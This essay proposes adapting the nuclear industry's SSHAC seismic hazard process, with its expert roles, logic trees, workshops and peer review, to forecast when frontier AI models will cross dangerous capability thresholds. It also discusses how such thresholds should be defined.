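# Forecasting Dangerous AI Capabilities with the Expert Methods of Seismic Hazard Analysis

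## Dangerous capability thresholds and the seismic practice

A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or government should take extra precautions. The companies that build the most capable models publish such thresholds and need to estimate roughly when a model will cross one. Nuclear regulators have long had a similar problem with earthquakes. They need to know how often strong shaking will hit a power plant, but the record of large earthquakes is short and qualified experts interpret it differently. Since 1997 they have had a formal procedure for this, the SSHAC process, named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee that wrote it. A team evaluates the competing expert models and integrates them into one documented probability distribution, wide enough to reflect the remaining uncertainty.

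No published study appears to have applied the SSHAC process to AI capabilities. Using it to forecast threshold crossings is a proposal.

### Thresholds and lead time

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm and defines a Critical Capability Level for each as the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Other developers use different names for their thresholds but watch much the same areas. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three of them: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

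A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber offense, roughly, when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. For biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at systems that could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon of catastrophic potential. The same policy's threshold for automated AI research is met if AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress.

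The first of these has already caused trouble. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from evaluations run over the previous few days. Eleven days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems, and the company had postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Some of that disruption came from a separate security incident, but OpenAI still had days of notice for work that takes weeks or months.

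A test can show that a model may have crossed a threshold, but by then the developer should already have spent months preparing. Scores can also change quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach High, the level below Critical. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise applies some precautions before a model reaches a threshold. This is a sensible approach for a company that has no forecast, but it doesn't help the company decide which slow and expensive precaution to start first.

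Anthropic's first policy required tests to leave a safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. In an October 2024 entry in its policy log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it could not confidently make predictions about that margin with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough guesses, and it noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. By February 2026, the company found it hard even to rule out that an existing model had crossed its threshold for automated research.

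### Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) calculates how often ground shaking at a site is expected to exceed each level. The engineer Allin Cornell set out the method in 1968. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) describes its two inputs. The first describes where earthquakes occur, how often, and how big they are. The second describes how the shaking from each earthquake travels to the site.

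The committee's own 1997 report, by Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, gives the arithmetic. Analysts divide the region into sources, which may be single faults or broad zones. Each source gets a yearly rate of earthquakes above some size that matters to engineers, such as magnitude 5, and a rule for how that rate splits between small and large ones. Under the usual rule, each further unit of magnitude makes an earthquake roughly ten times rarer, up to the largest the source can produce. A ground-motion model then gives the typical shaking for a given magnitude and distance, plus a spread, because two earthquakes of the same size at the same distance do not shake a site equally. The pieces combine as follows:

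λ(a) = Σ ν ∬ P(A > a | m, r) f(m) f(r) dm dr

Here λ(a) is the yearly rate at which shaking A exceeds the level a, and ν is the yearly number of earthquakes on one source. The functions f(m) and f(r) describe how those earthquakes are distributed across magnitudes m and distances r. The term P(A > a | m, r) is the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r shakes the site harder than a. The sum runs over all the sources.

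Suppose, for illustration, that a site has one source, which produces an earthquake above magnitude 5 every 50 years on average, so ν is 0.02. Suppose also that the double integral is 0.05, meaning that one in twenty of those earthquakes shakes the site harder than 0.3 g (three tenths of the acceleration of gravity). Then λ is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or once in a thousand years on average. If earthquakes occur independently, the chance of shaking that hard at least once in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which is about 5% over 50 years.

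Repeating the calculation for weaker and stronger shaking gives the hazard curve, which slopes downward because violent shaking is rarer than mild shaking. Engineers often start with a yearly rate that society can tolerate and use the curve to find the shaking that the plant must withstand.

### Epistemic uncertainty and aleatory variability

Suppose somebody draws a coin from a box that holds both fair coins and coins weighted to land heads seven times in ten. Not knowing which kind of coin it is is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. A few hundred tosses would remove nearly all of it. But even someone who knows which kind it is can't be sure how the next toss will land. This is aleatory variability, the variability that remains even if a given model is right.

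Budnitz and colleagues use a thought experiment to make the same distinction for earthquakes. If seismologists had several thousand years of records from a site, their epistemic uncertainty would shrink to almost nothing, but the strongest shaking of the coming year would still be a matter of chance.

The committee conceded that the division between chance and epistemic uncertainty is somewhat arbitrary, because a better model can make what looked like chance predictable. In 1994 a critic, Veneziano, argued that a decision maker cares only about total uncertainty. The committee replied that separating the two makes analysts ask of every assumption whether it holds and what the alternatives are. I think the practical benefit is a more persuasive reason to separate them. Research can reduce only the epistemic part, so the size of that part indicates whether it is worth delaying a decision to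 study the problem.

The committee also gave a small example of the problem with reporting only an average. In it, analysts give a weight of 0.4 to the hypothesis that a damaging event happens once in 100 years, and 0.6 to the hypothesis that it happens once in 1,000 years. Over 50 years, the first rate implies a 39% chance of at least one event and the second a 5% chance. The weighted average is 19%, which matches neither hypothesis. So analysts draw a family of hazard curves, one for each combination of models, and report its fractiles. A fractile is the value below which a given share of the total weight falls. If the analysts have done their work well, they can be 85% confident that the true curve lies below the 85th fractile.

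Averages are also sensitive to a single extreme estimate. The mean rate in the example is 0.0046 per year and the median is 0.001. If a second team agreed with the first on everything except the pessimistic rate, which it put at once in 10 years, the mean would rise almost ninefold, to 0.0406, while the median would stay the same.

### The EPRI and Livermore studies

Something similar happened in the American nuclear industry. In the 1980s two groups estimated seismic hazard curves for nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains, and both published their results in 1989. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covered all 69 sites with operating plants. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, covered most of the same sites.

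The two studies had a lot in common but used their experts differently. Livermore questioned experts one by one, in separate exercises for earthquake sources and for ground motion, and its own staff then combined the answers. EPRI grouped its geoscientists into teams and questioned each team about sources. For ground motion, it relied on a weighted combination of models that its analysts had developed.

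For most sites the mean hazard curves differed significantly, while the medians were much closer. The gap affected policy and caused what Budnitz and colleagues call "considerable consternation". Several follow-up studies tried to explain it, but none fully succeeded.

In early 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member committee, with Robert Budnitz as chairman. The committee recommended a better method for future studies instead of settling the dispute between the two existing ones, as some of those involved had wanted. Its main conclusion was that differences between hazard studies come from procedure more than from earth science. This is an informed judgment, based on long discussions with people from both projects but no forensic audit of either.

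It lists specific procedural faults. Responsibility for the final numbers was so diffuse that no one clearly held it. Experts had too little time to argue face to face, and some defended a favorite model when their job was to evaluate all of them. Many studies also decided in advance to weight every expert equally, which let a single extreme answer distort the mean. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes an expert in an earlier study who gave a probability of one to future earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that opinion a fifth of the total weight, even if only one specialist in a hundred would hold it.

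The 1997 guidelines therefore deal mostly with who advocates a model, who evaluates it, who answers for the result and who reviews the work. The committee also set itself a test that goes back to 1989. Two groups that follow the guidance independently should get results that overlap within their stated uncertainties. It is harder to establish whether any single study has captured the range of informed opinion, and Hanks and colleagues point out that the guidelines contain no metric for this.

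### The same situation in AI

The committee's members thought their principles would apply to other fields, and Budnitz and colleagues name flood risk and climate change as examples. Analysts had already used the process to assess volcanic hazard at a site in Nevada. The procedure was necessary because informed people interpret the same evidence through different models and reach different answers, and the same is true in AI forecasting.

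In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator with access to private company data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

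Days later, Anthropic gave two answers of its own, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts. On November 9, the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first is based on one model's observed abilities and the second on a projection.

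Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from METR's findings that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He added that the extrapolation could fail if the estimates are wrong or progress hits a bottleneck. By his summary, METR put the current pace of progress at about twice its earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. The baselines may not match exactly, but the interval extends well below and well above that threshold, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it has been crossed.

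Forecasters can draw different conclusions from the same two data points. Axios reported hacking scores of 27% in August 2025 and 76% in November. A straight line through these scores reaches 99% about six weeks after the second one. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and slows as it nears the top, takes almost five months. Uncertainty about which curve is right is epistemic, while the scatter of individual models around the right curve is aleatory variability. Choosing a curve would not establish whether a score of 99% amounts to a dangerous capability.

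AI risk researchers have borrowed from nuclear safety before, but mostly tools other than the SSHAC process. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces one line of current work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. The paper reviews five research traditions, and SSHAC is not among them. It also finds no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modeling.

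The most similar work in AI is probably *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which cites nuclear practice as a reason to rely on expert judgment. Its experts estimate how much a language model of a given ability would help an attacker. They follow the IDEA protocol, in which they investigate, discuss and estimate again before their answers are combined. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) similarly uses expert judgment to turn test scores into risk estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is much larger, with 272 experts, and ranks risks using the Delphi method of repeated questioning with feedback. These projects assess how much harm a capability could do, or which harms matter most. A SSHAC study would instead have to start from the rival models of AI progress and produce a probability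 of crossing a threshold by each date.

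## How a seismic hazard study is run

The committee's 1997 guidelines left much of the practical detail open, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has filled it in twice, using what teams learned from completed studies. *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) explains the reasoning more fully. The NRC wrote *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) for future studies to follow. Neither document is legally binding. The process has four levels of effort, and studies for American nuclear plants usually use Level 3, the second most demanding.

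At every level, the NRC requires five features:

1. Every participant has a defined role with stated responsibilities.
2. A team objectively evaluates all the data, models and methods that could bear on the hazard.
3. The team integrates what it has learned into a model that contains both a best estimate and the uncertainty around it.
4. The report explains what the team considered and why it decided as it did, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation.
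5. Independent reviewers follow the work from an early stage and write a closing letter on whether it met its goals.

A study must also intend from the start to follow the process. By that standard, many seismic hazard studies, perhaps most, are not SSHAC studies at any level. An AI study could adopt all five features unchanged. Its problems would be finding people for the roles and getting access to the data.

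### Center, body and range

The goal is to capture the center, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations. An interpretation is technically defensible if it survives challenge and someone can justify it in writing. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its outer limits. In an AI forecast, to use invented numbers, the center might be a median crossing date in mid-2028. The body might put two thirds of the probability within a year of that date, and the range might run from early 2027 to beyond 2040.

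The 1997 committee had worded the goal differently, as the distribution that the "larger informed technical community" would produce if its members did the study themselves. By "informed" it meant people who had seen the project's whole database and gone through its debates. Some readers missed this and thought the goal was a poll of specialists, so in 2012 the NRC changed the wording. A SSHAC team has to reason from evidence to a conclusion and defend each step, which a poll of opinions doesn't require. Surveys that ask AI researchers when some capability will arrive are polls, and a SSHAC team could treat them as one piece of evidence among others.

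The team arranges its models in a logic tree, a branching diagram in which each branch is an alternative model or value with a weight between 0 and 1. If the team finds a published model indefensible, it removes the model and writes down why. The NRC does not allow teams to keep implausible models with tiny weights just to look inclusive. Keeping them would defeat the purpose of evaluating models, make the calculation larger and perhaps distort the result.

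Suppose the defensible models all give a yearly rate of 0.001 for some level of shaking, and a discredited model gives 0.1. A weight of only 2% on the discredited model raises the mean rate to about 0.003, three times the defensible figure. Similarly, a 2% weight on a model that predicts an AI threshold crossing next month adds two percentage points to next month's probability, which may be more than all the defensible models contribute together.

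Distributions can also be too narrow. People tend to underestimate how much they don't know, and the published models may not cover everything that could happen. If every published AI forecast fits a smooth trend to the same test scores, the team may have to build its own model with a stall or a sudden jump. Because the guidelines contain no metric for success, confidence in the result has to come from how the team worked and what its reviewers concluded.

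### Who does what

The right-hand column of this table is a proposal for staffing an AI study.

| Role | Work in a seismic study | Possible counterpart in an AI study |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays for the study and owns the report | A government body and several AI companies, jointly |
| Project manager | Runs the schedule, budget and contracts, and passes messages between the sponsor, the team and the reviewers | A contractor with no stake in an AI company |
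| Resource expert | Presents a data set and its flaws without arguing for a model | Independent evaluators and laboratory staff who ran the tests |
| Proponent expert | Argues for a particular model and defends it under questioning | Authors of rival forecasts, including laboratory staff and people who expect slow progress |
| Technical integration team | Judges all the models, builds the logic tree and answers for the result | Independent AI researchers, statisticians, forecasters, and specialists in security or biology |
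| Hazard analyst | Runs the calculations | A statistician who can program |
| Participatory peer review panel | Follows the study throughout and writes the closing letter | Senior researchers from outside the project, some with SSHAC experience |
| Observer | Attends workshops and may comment at the end of the day | Regulators and staff of the sponsors |

The sponsor of a seismic study is often the plant's owner, who would presumably prefer a low hazard. To deal with this, the NRC limits the sponsor's contact with the study. Once work has begun, the sponsor gets progress reports through the project manager and can change the schedule or the list of deliverables, but otherwise stays out. Several organizations can also sponsor a study together. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute did this for a Level 3 study of earthquake sources across the central and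 eastern United States, which finished in 2011. According to the NRC, the study had an integration team of about 15 people and eight reviewers. Joint sponsorship would suit AI, because people would have good reason to distrust a forecast about a company's models if that company alone had paid for it.

Proponents and evaluators need different attitudes. A proponent should argue forcefully for one model. The evaluators on the integration team set the models' weights, so an evaluator who is still arguing for a favorite is both advocate and judge. This can happen without bad faith, because people lean toward models that they or their acquaintances wrote, which they know better. Hanks and colleagues observe that people who are experts on their own models can be surprisingly ignorant of other people's.

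The best-qualified evaluators have often published models themselves, so the NRC lets people switch roles. A member of the integration team may act as a proponent at a set point, as long as everyone in the room knows about the switch and the member then goes back to judging impartially. Some people who have done this volunteered weaknesses in their own models, and some advised the team not to use them. An AI researcher with a published forecast could join the team on the same terms, and would have to criticize that forecast as freely as any other.

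The team shares what the NRC calls intellectual ownership of the result. By the end, every member must be able to explain and defend the whole distribution, including the parts that a colleague built. The reviewers check that the team considered everything relevant, gave good reasons for its choices and followed the process. They don't judge whether they would have chosen the same weights themselves.

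### Conflicts of interest and confidential data

Someone with a conflict of interest may still take part in a seismic study. The NRC recommends disclosing conflicts at the start. It accepts that in such a small field the reviewers and the team will probably know each other and may be working together elsewhere. It prefers an integration team that no single organization dominates. Reviewers serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. If a team member keeps taking sides, the team's leader has to raise the problem and, if nothing changes, remove the person.

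The personal stakes are probably larger in AI. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and a forecast could raise or lower the value of those shares. An early crossing date might bring expensive precautions and delays, but it might also persuade investors that the company's models are improving quickly. So a team couldn't correct for the bias by assuming it always runs in one direction.

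Laboratory staff could reasonably take part as resource experts and proponents after disclosing their shares and options, but current employees and shareholders would stay off the integration team and the review panel. This is stricter than the seismic practice, and it would leave some of the people who know the newest models best with no say over the weights in the forecast. The team could recover some of their knowledge by questioning them in the workshops. Outsiders should make the same disclosures, because some evaluators depend on companies for access or money, and some forecasters have staked their reputations on a published date.

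Confidential data are harder to accommodate, because all the evaluators need the same database and outsiders must be able to repeat the calculation. Seismic teams do use private data, such as results from commercial exploration, and each project's contract specifies what the team will release. An AI company could show unpublished test results to the integration team and the reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, much as METR has seen private company data.

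The team could then run its calculation with and without the private data and publish both forecasts. Readers would at least learn how much the result depended on evidence they could not inspect, and the reviewers could confirm that they had inspected it themselves. Companies would probably not agree to this if their rivals' employees were on the team, which is another reason to keep those employees off it.

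### The plan, the people and the database

A study begins with a project plan. The project manager usually writes it with the project technical integrator, who coordinates the scientific work. The plan covers what the study is for, who will do what and when, and what the sponsor will receive. The reviewers then check that it is workable.

The plan must state how rare an event the study will cover. Designers of nuclear plants generally want to know the level of shaking with a yearly frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, but a full risk analysis may need frequencies as low as 1 in 100 million. The NRC does not allow teams to extend the hazard curve afterwards, because the range of frequencies affects which models they need to consider. An AI plan would state the capability threshold, the dates and the smallest probability that would change somebody's decision. For example, if a company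 would start moving its systems to safer premises at a 2% chance of crossing the threshold within six months, the team has to work on the tail of the distribution from the start.

The sponsor appoints the project manager, who picks the project technical integrator and the chair of the review panel. The leaders of the integration teams then choose their members, subject to approval. They look for people with a strong record in the subject, enough time for the whole project and the ability to argue politely and change their minds. The NRC advises putting these criteria in writing, partly because written criteria give grounds for removing someone who fails to meet them.

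Many seismic studies have one team for earthquake sources and another for ground motion. An AI study might similarly have one team for how fast capabilities grow and another for how test scores relate to real danger. Few AI researchers will have worked on a SSHAC study, so some of the leaders would have to come from seismology. PEGASOS, a Swiss study and the first outside the United States to use the SSHAC guidelines, also brought in leaders from elsewhere. Hanks and colleagues report that its evaluators were all from European countries, but its discussion leaders came from America because nobody in Europe had equivalent experience.

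The team also needs a common database of published papers, unpublished reports, maps and data files, all available to every evaluator. Any disagreement that remains at the end should then come from judgment, not from one evaluator having missed a paper that another had read. The NRC warns against rejecting data merely because the people who collected them had no formal quality program. Doing so could exclude useful university and government data.

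Teams may also commission new measurements. The NRC insisted in 2012 that a project should not ask experts to guess a value it could reasonably measure with its time and money. New data often reduce uncertainty, but they sometimes show that earlier estimates were too confident. An AI team could gather published and private test results and fill the gaps, for example by running older models on a new hacking test to get a longer trend.

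### The workshops and the model

A Level 3 study has at least three workshops. Each usually lasts three to five days and brings together 25 to 50 people.

The first workshop covers issues and data. Rough calculations show which unknowns affect the hazard most, so that participants don't spend time on details that hardly matter. The NRC recommends showing only relative results at this stage, because evaluators could keep an actual hazard figure in mind for the rest of the project. Resource experts then present their data. They tend to start interpreting it too, and the boundary between data and interpretation is often unclear. For example, a seismic reflection profile is an image of underground layers, but someone may already have drawn faults on it.

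An AI workshop would have the same difficulty when a speaker used a model's score on a hacking test to infer what the model could do to a real company. The rough calculations might show whether the forecast depends more on how fast models improve or on the score at which they become dangerous.

At the second workshop, proponents defend rival models. The leader of the integration team tries to schedule opposing views on the same topic side by side. Proponents present their evidence, answer the team's questions and admit their assumptions. They also estimate how much support their view has among other specialists. The leader has to help poor speakers so that the team doesn't judge a model by the quality of the talk. The leader also has to make sure that somebody presents the models of people who couldn't come. The reviewers only observe, but they can raise concerns at the end of each day.

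In an AI study, one session might pair a researcher who expects the trend in test scores to continue with one who expects it to flatten as computing power or training data runs short. Another might cover whether AI will speed up its own development. The integration team would ask each researcher what evidence would change their mind.

Most of the modeling happens between workshops, in closed working meetings that one or two reviewers may watch. The NRC suggests holding at least four of these meetings. The team chooses branches and weights, and it nearly always has to build a new model because the existing ones rarely fit the site. In a study for BC Hydro, the electric utility of British Columbia, the ground-motion team found the existing equations inadequate for subduction earthquakes, which occur where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. According to the NRC, the team developed a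 single new equation and created the branches by adding uncertainty to it. An AI team might find that no published model connects test scores to the threshold in its plan, and have to develop one.

The third workshop tests the preliminary model. The hazard analyst shows how much each branch changes the result and how much of the total uncertainty comes from each part of the tree. The team uses these sensitivity results to decide where to spend its remaining time, but they do not justify removing branches that look awkward. The reviewers, who until now have been observers, question the team directly because a serious objection would be much harder to deal with once the report is written.

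The AI equivalent might show, for example, that half the spread in crossing dates came from a single disagreement about whether AI can do AI research. The team would then focus on that disagreement and do little more work on the rest of the tree.

### The final calculation and the closing letter

After the third workshop, the team revises its model and records the final version in a hazard input document. The document lists every branch and weight but omits the justifications, so that the analyst has nothing to interpret. The reviewers read it, and the team explains the model to them at a separate briefing before the analyst runs the final calculation. The calculation produces a mean hazard curve and at least the 5th, 15th, 50th, 85th and 95th fractiles. An AI study would use dates instead of levels of shaking. For each date, it would give the mean probability that an AI model had crossed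 the threshold by then, with the same fractiles.

The report has to make sense to someone who reads it years later, so it covers the data and models the team left out as well as those it used. The study of the central and eastern United States included tables of all the data the team considered, with notes on how much it relied on each item. An AI report would need such tables even more, because the evidence goes out of date faster. It should also give a cutoff date and name the newest AI models the team examined.

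The reviewers comment in writing after every workshop and on the draft report, and the team replies in writing. When the final report is ready, the reviewers write the closure letter, judging whether the study followed the process, whether the model captures the center, body and range, and whether the documentation is complete. The regulator then makes its own decision. The NRC considers it highly unlikely that a regulator would reject a properly conducted study, but does not guarantee acceptance.

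The letter for an AI study would go to the sponsors and to any government agency that planned to use the forecast. In a country where no regulator checks such forecasts, the letter might be the only independent judgment available. The sponsors should agree in advance to publish it, even if it is critical of the study.

### The contrast with classical elicitation

In classical expert elicitation, an interviewer asks selected experts narrow questions, such as asking a climate scientist how much the world would warm under given conditions. The interviewer assumes that the experts already have the answers and needs skill to draw them out. The experts work independently so that they don't influence each other, and the interviewer may give more weight to those who do well on questions with known answers.

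The NRC describes the SSHAC process as nearly the reverse. Evaluators need a strong background, but they become experts on the particular question during the project, by studying the database and arguing with proponents and each other. They don't have to agree, but any remaining differences should reflect real uncertainty, not misunderstanding. The NRC adds that experts on rare events can't be truly independent, because they all rely on the same few data. AI forecasters aren't truly independent either, since many of them use the same public test results.

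Each evaluator also has to estimate the whole distribution of defensible interpretations, not just report a personal view. The NRC therefore argues that the usual worries about the number of experts and whether they represent the field do not apply. This argument assumes that a different group of qualified people would reach much the same distribution.

A 2002 trial offers some support. Experts on the southeastern United States began with fairly different maps of earthquake sources and, after long discussion, accepted a single map that incorporated all their opinions. The NRC attributes this agreement to the removal of artificial differences, without coercion. That may be right, but the experts may also have deferred to each other, and one group's agreement cannot rule that out. A second team working separately would be a better check, and this would be convenient to try in AI because the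 second team could reuse the same database.

### Biases

The evaluators can also make systematic mistakes that they don't notice. The NRC names five, to which the examples from AI are additions:

- Overconfidence makes people overestimate what they know, so their ranges are too narrow.
- Anchoring makes them hold on to an early number or model when new evidence should move them further. A famous forecast of the date of human-level AI could have this effect.
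- Availability makes them give too much weight to whatever is recent, dramatic or familiar, such as last week's model release.
- Coherence, or vividness, makes an event seem more likely because there is a good story about it.
- People also ignore conditioning events, meaning that they leave important assumptions unstated. A forecaster may assume without mentioning it that the supply of computer chips will continue to grow.

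Deliberate attempts to influence the outcome are a separate problem, which the rules on conflicts of interest address.

The NRC says studies have found that the most effective remedy is simply to make experts aware of these biases and encourage them to resist. This seems optimistic, and the NRC admits that its treatment of the subject is simplified and unlikely to reflect the latest research. Team leaders also counter the biases by asking evaluators how far the truth could lie from the best estimate, why they prefer one model and what they are assuming. The NRC also advises against writing up the preliminary model in detail, because people who have spent weeks on a text are reluctant to change the model it describes.

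Sometimes the sponsor anchors the team's estimate. If it has already chosen a reactor design that can withstand a certain level of shaking, the team may feel pressure to find a hazard below that level. In such a study, the NRC does not want the evaluators to know the numerical results halfway through. A forecasting team at an AI company that had already announced a release date would face similar pressure and could take the same precaution.

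### The four levels

All four levels have the same goal and the same five features. What changes is the number of people and how much they interact.

A Level 1 study needs about two people on the integration team and two reviewers, and relies mainly on the literature. At Level 2, the team also contacts outside experts individually, has them confirm in writing that it recorded the conversations accurately, and uses test calculations to revise a preliminary model. Level 3 adds the workshops, a team of five or more, and usually a panel of four to seven reviewers. Effort increases most between Levels 2 and 3.

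At Level 4, several experts or small teams each build their own logic tree. A technical facilitator integrator meets them separately, runs their discussions and combines the trees, normally with equal weights. PEGASOS worked this way, with four teams of three for earthquake sources, five individual experts for ground motion and four for the effect of local soil. The combined tree had about 10²⁶ possible paths. In an AI study at this level, several panelists would each produce a complete forecast, while a Level 1 study might be done by two analysts with two reviewers.

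Hanks and colleagues thought in 2009 that Level 4 offered more assurance than Level 3. When a single team makes the estimate, as in Level 3, people can always ask whether a different team would have captured the same distribution. Level 4's separate estimates help answer that question. The NRC says a drawback of Level 4 is that experts may feel responsible only for their own tree and not for the combined result. It considers the two levels equal in the assurance they give a regulator, and Level 3 has become more popular because it is less burdensome.

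The biggest test of Level 3 followed the Fukushima disaster of 2011. In 2012 the NRC asked the owners of every operating nuclear power reactor in the United States for information, and in response they re-evaluated the earthquake hazard at their sites. Some used existing regional Level 3 studies, and others commissioned new ones for their own sites. By 2018, according to the NRC, every nuclear power plant in the country had a Level 3 study as a basis for decisions about its seismic safety.

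## Defining the threshold to be forecast

A forecasting team has to define the event in words before it estimates any dates. No instrument can detect a dangerous capability the way one at a nuclear plant can record shaking above 0.3 g.

Forecasters have already had trouble with AI thresholds. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Several questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk level of its models in areas such as cybersecurity and persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers to that question. Anthropic also revises its policy often. Five versions took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Researchers should copy the threshold into their study plan, with a date, and forecast that text even if the company later changes it.

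### Capability or harm

A capability question is about what an AI system can do, while a harm question is about the damage it causes. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a harm question, whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. California's law on advanced AI uses a similar number of deaths but only $1 billion in damage, so a $5 billion cyberattack that killed nobody would count under California's definition but not the Institute's.

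The case for forecasting harm is that harm is what people want to prevent. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. A hacking score doesn't measure how many people will attack, how often, or how well their targets can defend themselves. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes a comparison with aviation, where the American regulator requires that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A company could use a harm forecast to check its precautions against a similar limit. Data can also prove a harm forecast wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures barely change, its makers know they have to revise it.

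But there is very little data on harm that AI has demonstrably caused, according to the same paper. Jackson and colleagues add that the standard databases of software vulnerabilities don't normally record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely. As more attackers use AI routinely, it will become harder to tell how much damage they would have done without it.

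Timing is probably the bigger problem. Companies need months to prepare, and a question about harm may not resolve until after the damage has occurred. Harm also depends on the precautions companies take. Forecasters might give a low probability of disaster because they expect a company to secure its systems. If the company then skips the security work because the probability is low, the forecast is no longer valid. Precautions can also affect capabilities by slowing development, but less directly.

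Seismologists have a similar division of labor. A hazard study covers the shaking, and engineers calculate separately whether the plant would survive it. In AI, harm models could help choose which level of capability to forecast, and a SSHAC study could then estimate when a model will reach it. As one way of connecting the two, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute gave 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) several hypothetical test results and asked, for each, how much AI progress would speed up and how society would change.

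### The system and its release

A language model on its own only produces text. To break into a computer network, it needs software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again. Jackson and colleagues therefore assess whole systems, including tools and interfaces. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models, but its signatories recognize that a risk assessment should consider the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs.

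A question about OpenAI's Critical level for cyber offense should allow any tools that evaluators can obtain by the test date. Limiting evaluators to today's tools would make the crossing look later than it was. An old model can also cross a threshold when someone writes better software for it, so the crossing date may not coincide with a model release.

The question also has to specify whether safeguards are switched on. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus was whether OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 that a system had scored High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks before safeguards. The score before safeguards is the right choice if the worry is theft, because a thief could probably remove the safeguards. If the worry is misuse by ordinary customers, the score with safeguards matters more.

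The next choice is whether to forecast internal or public release. OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra while the model was still unreleased, and a company could automate its own research without releasing anything. The developer therefore needs to know when the first capable model will exist, even internally. A software maker that has to fix flaws before strangers can exploit them may care more about the public release. The two events may be months apart, and a study can forecast both.

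Whether a government action meets a forecast's threshold can depend on when the AI system was released. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed on June 10, 2026, the American government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

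Anyone who predicted that a government would soon step in was largely right but got no credit. The institute was still right to apply its rule as written, because forecasters can't trust a question whose meaning changes after the event. A second question about restrictions imposed after release would have covered the directive.

### Success rate and spending

OpenAI's Critical level involves breaking into "many" well-defended systems, and a forecaster needs to replace "many" with a number. Suppose evaluators build copies of 20 such systems, and an AI breaks into each one on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the AI still has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of breaking into a given system at least once in 20 attempts. At $500 an attempt, 20 attempts would cost $10,000.

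Real attempts may not be independent. If the AI gets stuck at the same step every time, repetition won't help much, and a defender may notice the failures. It therefore seems better to set a budget for each target than a success rate for each attempt. The question might require the AI to break into at least 10 of the 20 systems, with no human help and no more than $50,000 per system.

Anthropic's policy already includes some details of this kind. It counts the company's models as able to replace its research staff only if the cost of doing so would be within a factor of five of competitive. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons assumes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, and compares it with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, evaluators would compare each new model with its recent predecessors,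 and small improvements could add up to a dangerous one without any single model appearing to cross the threshold.

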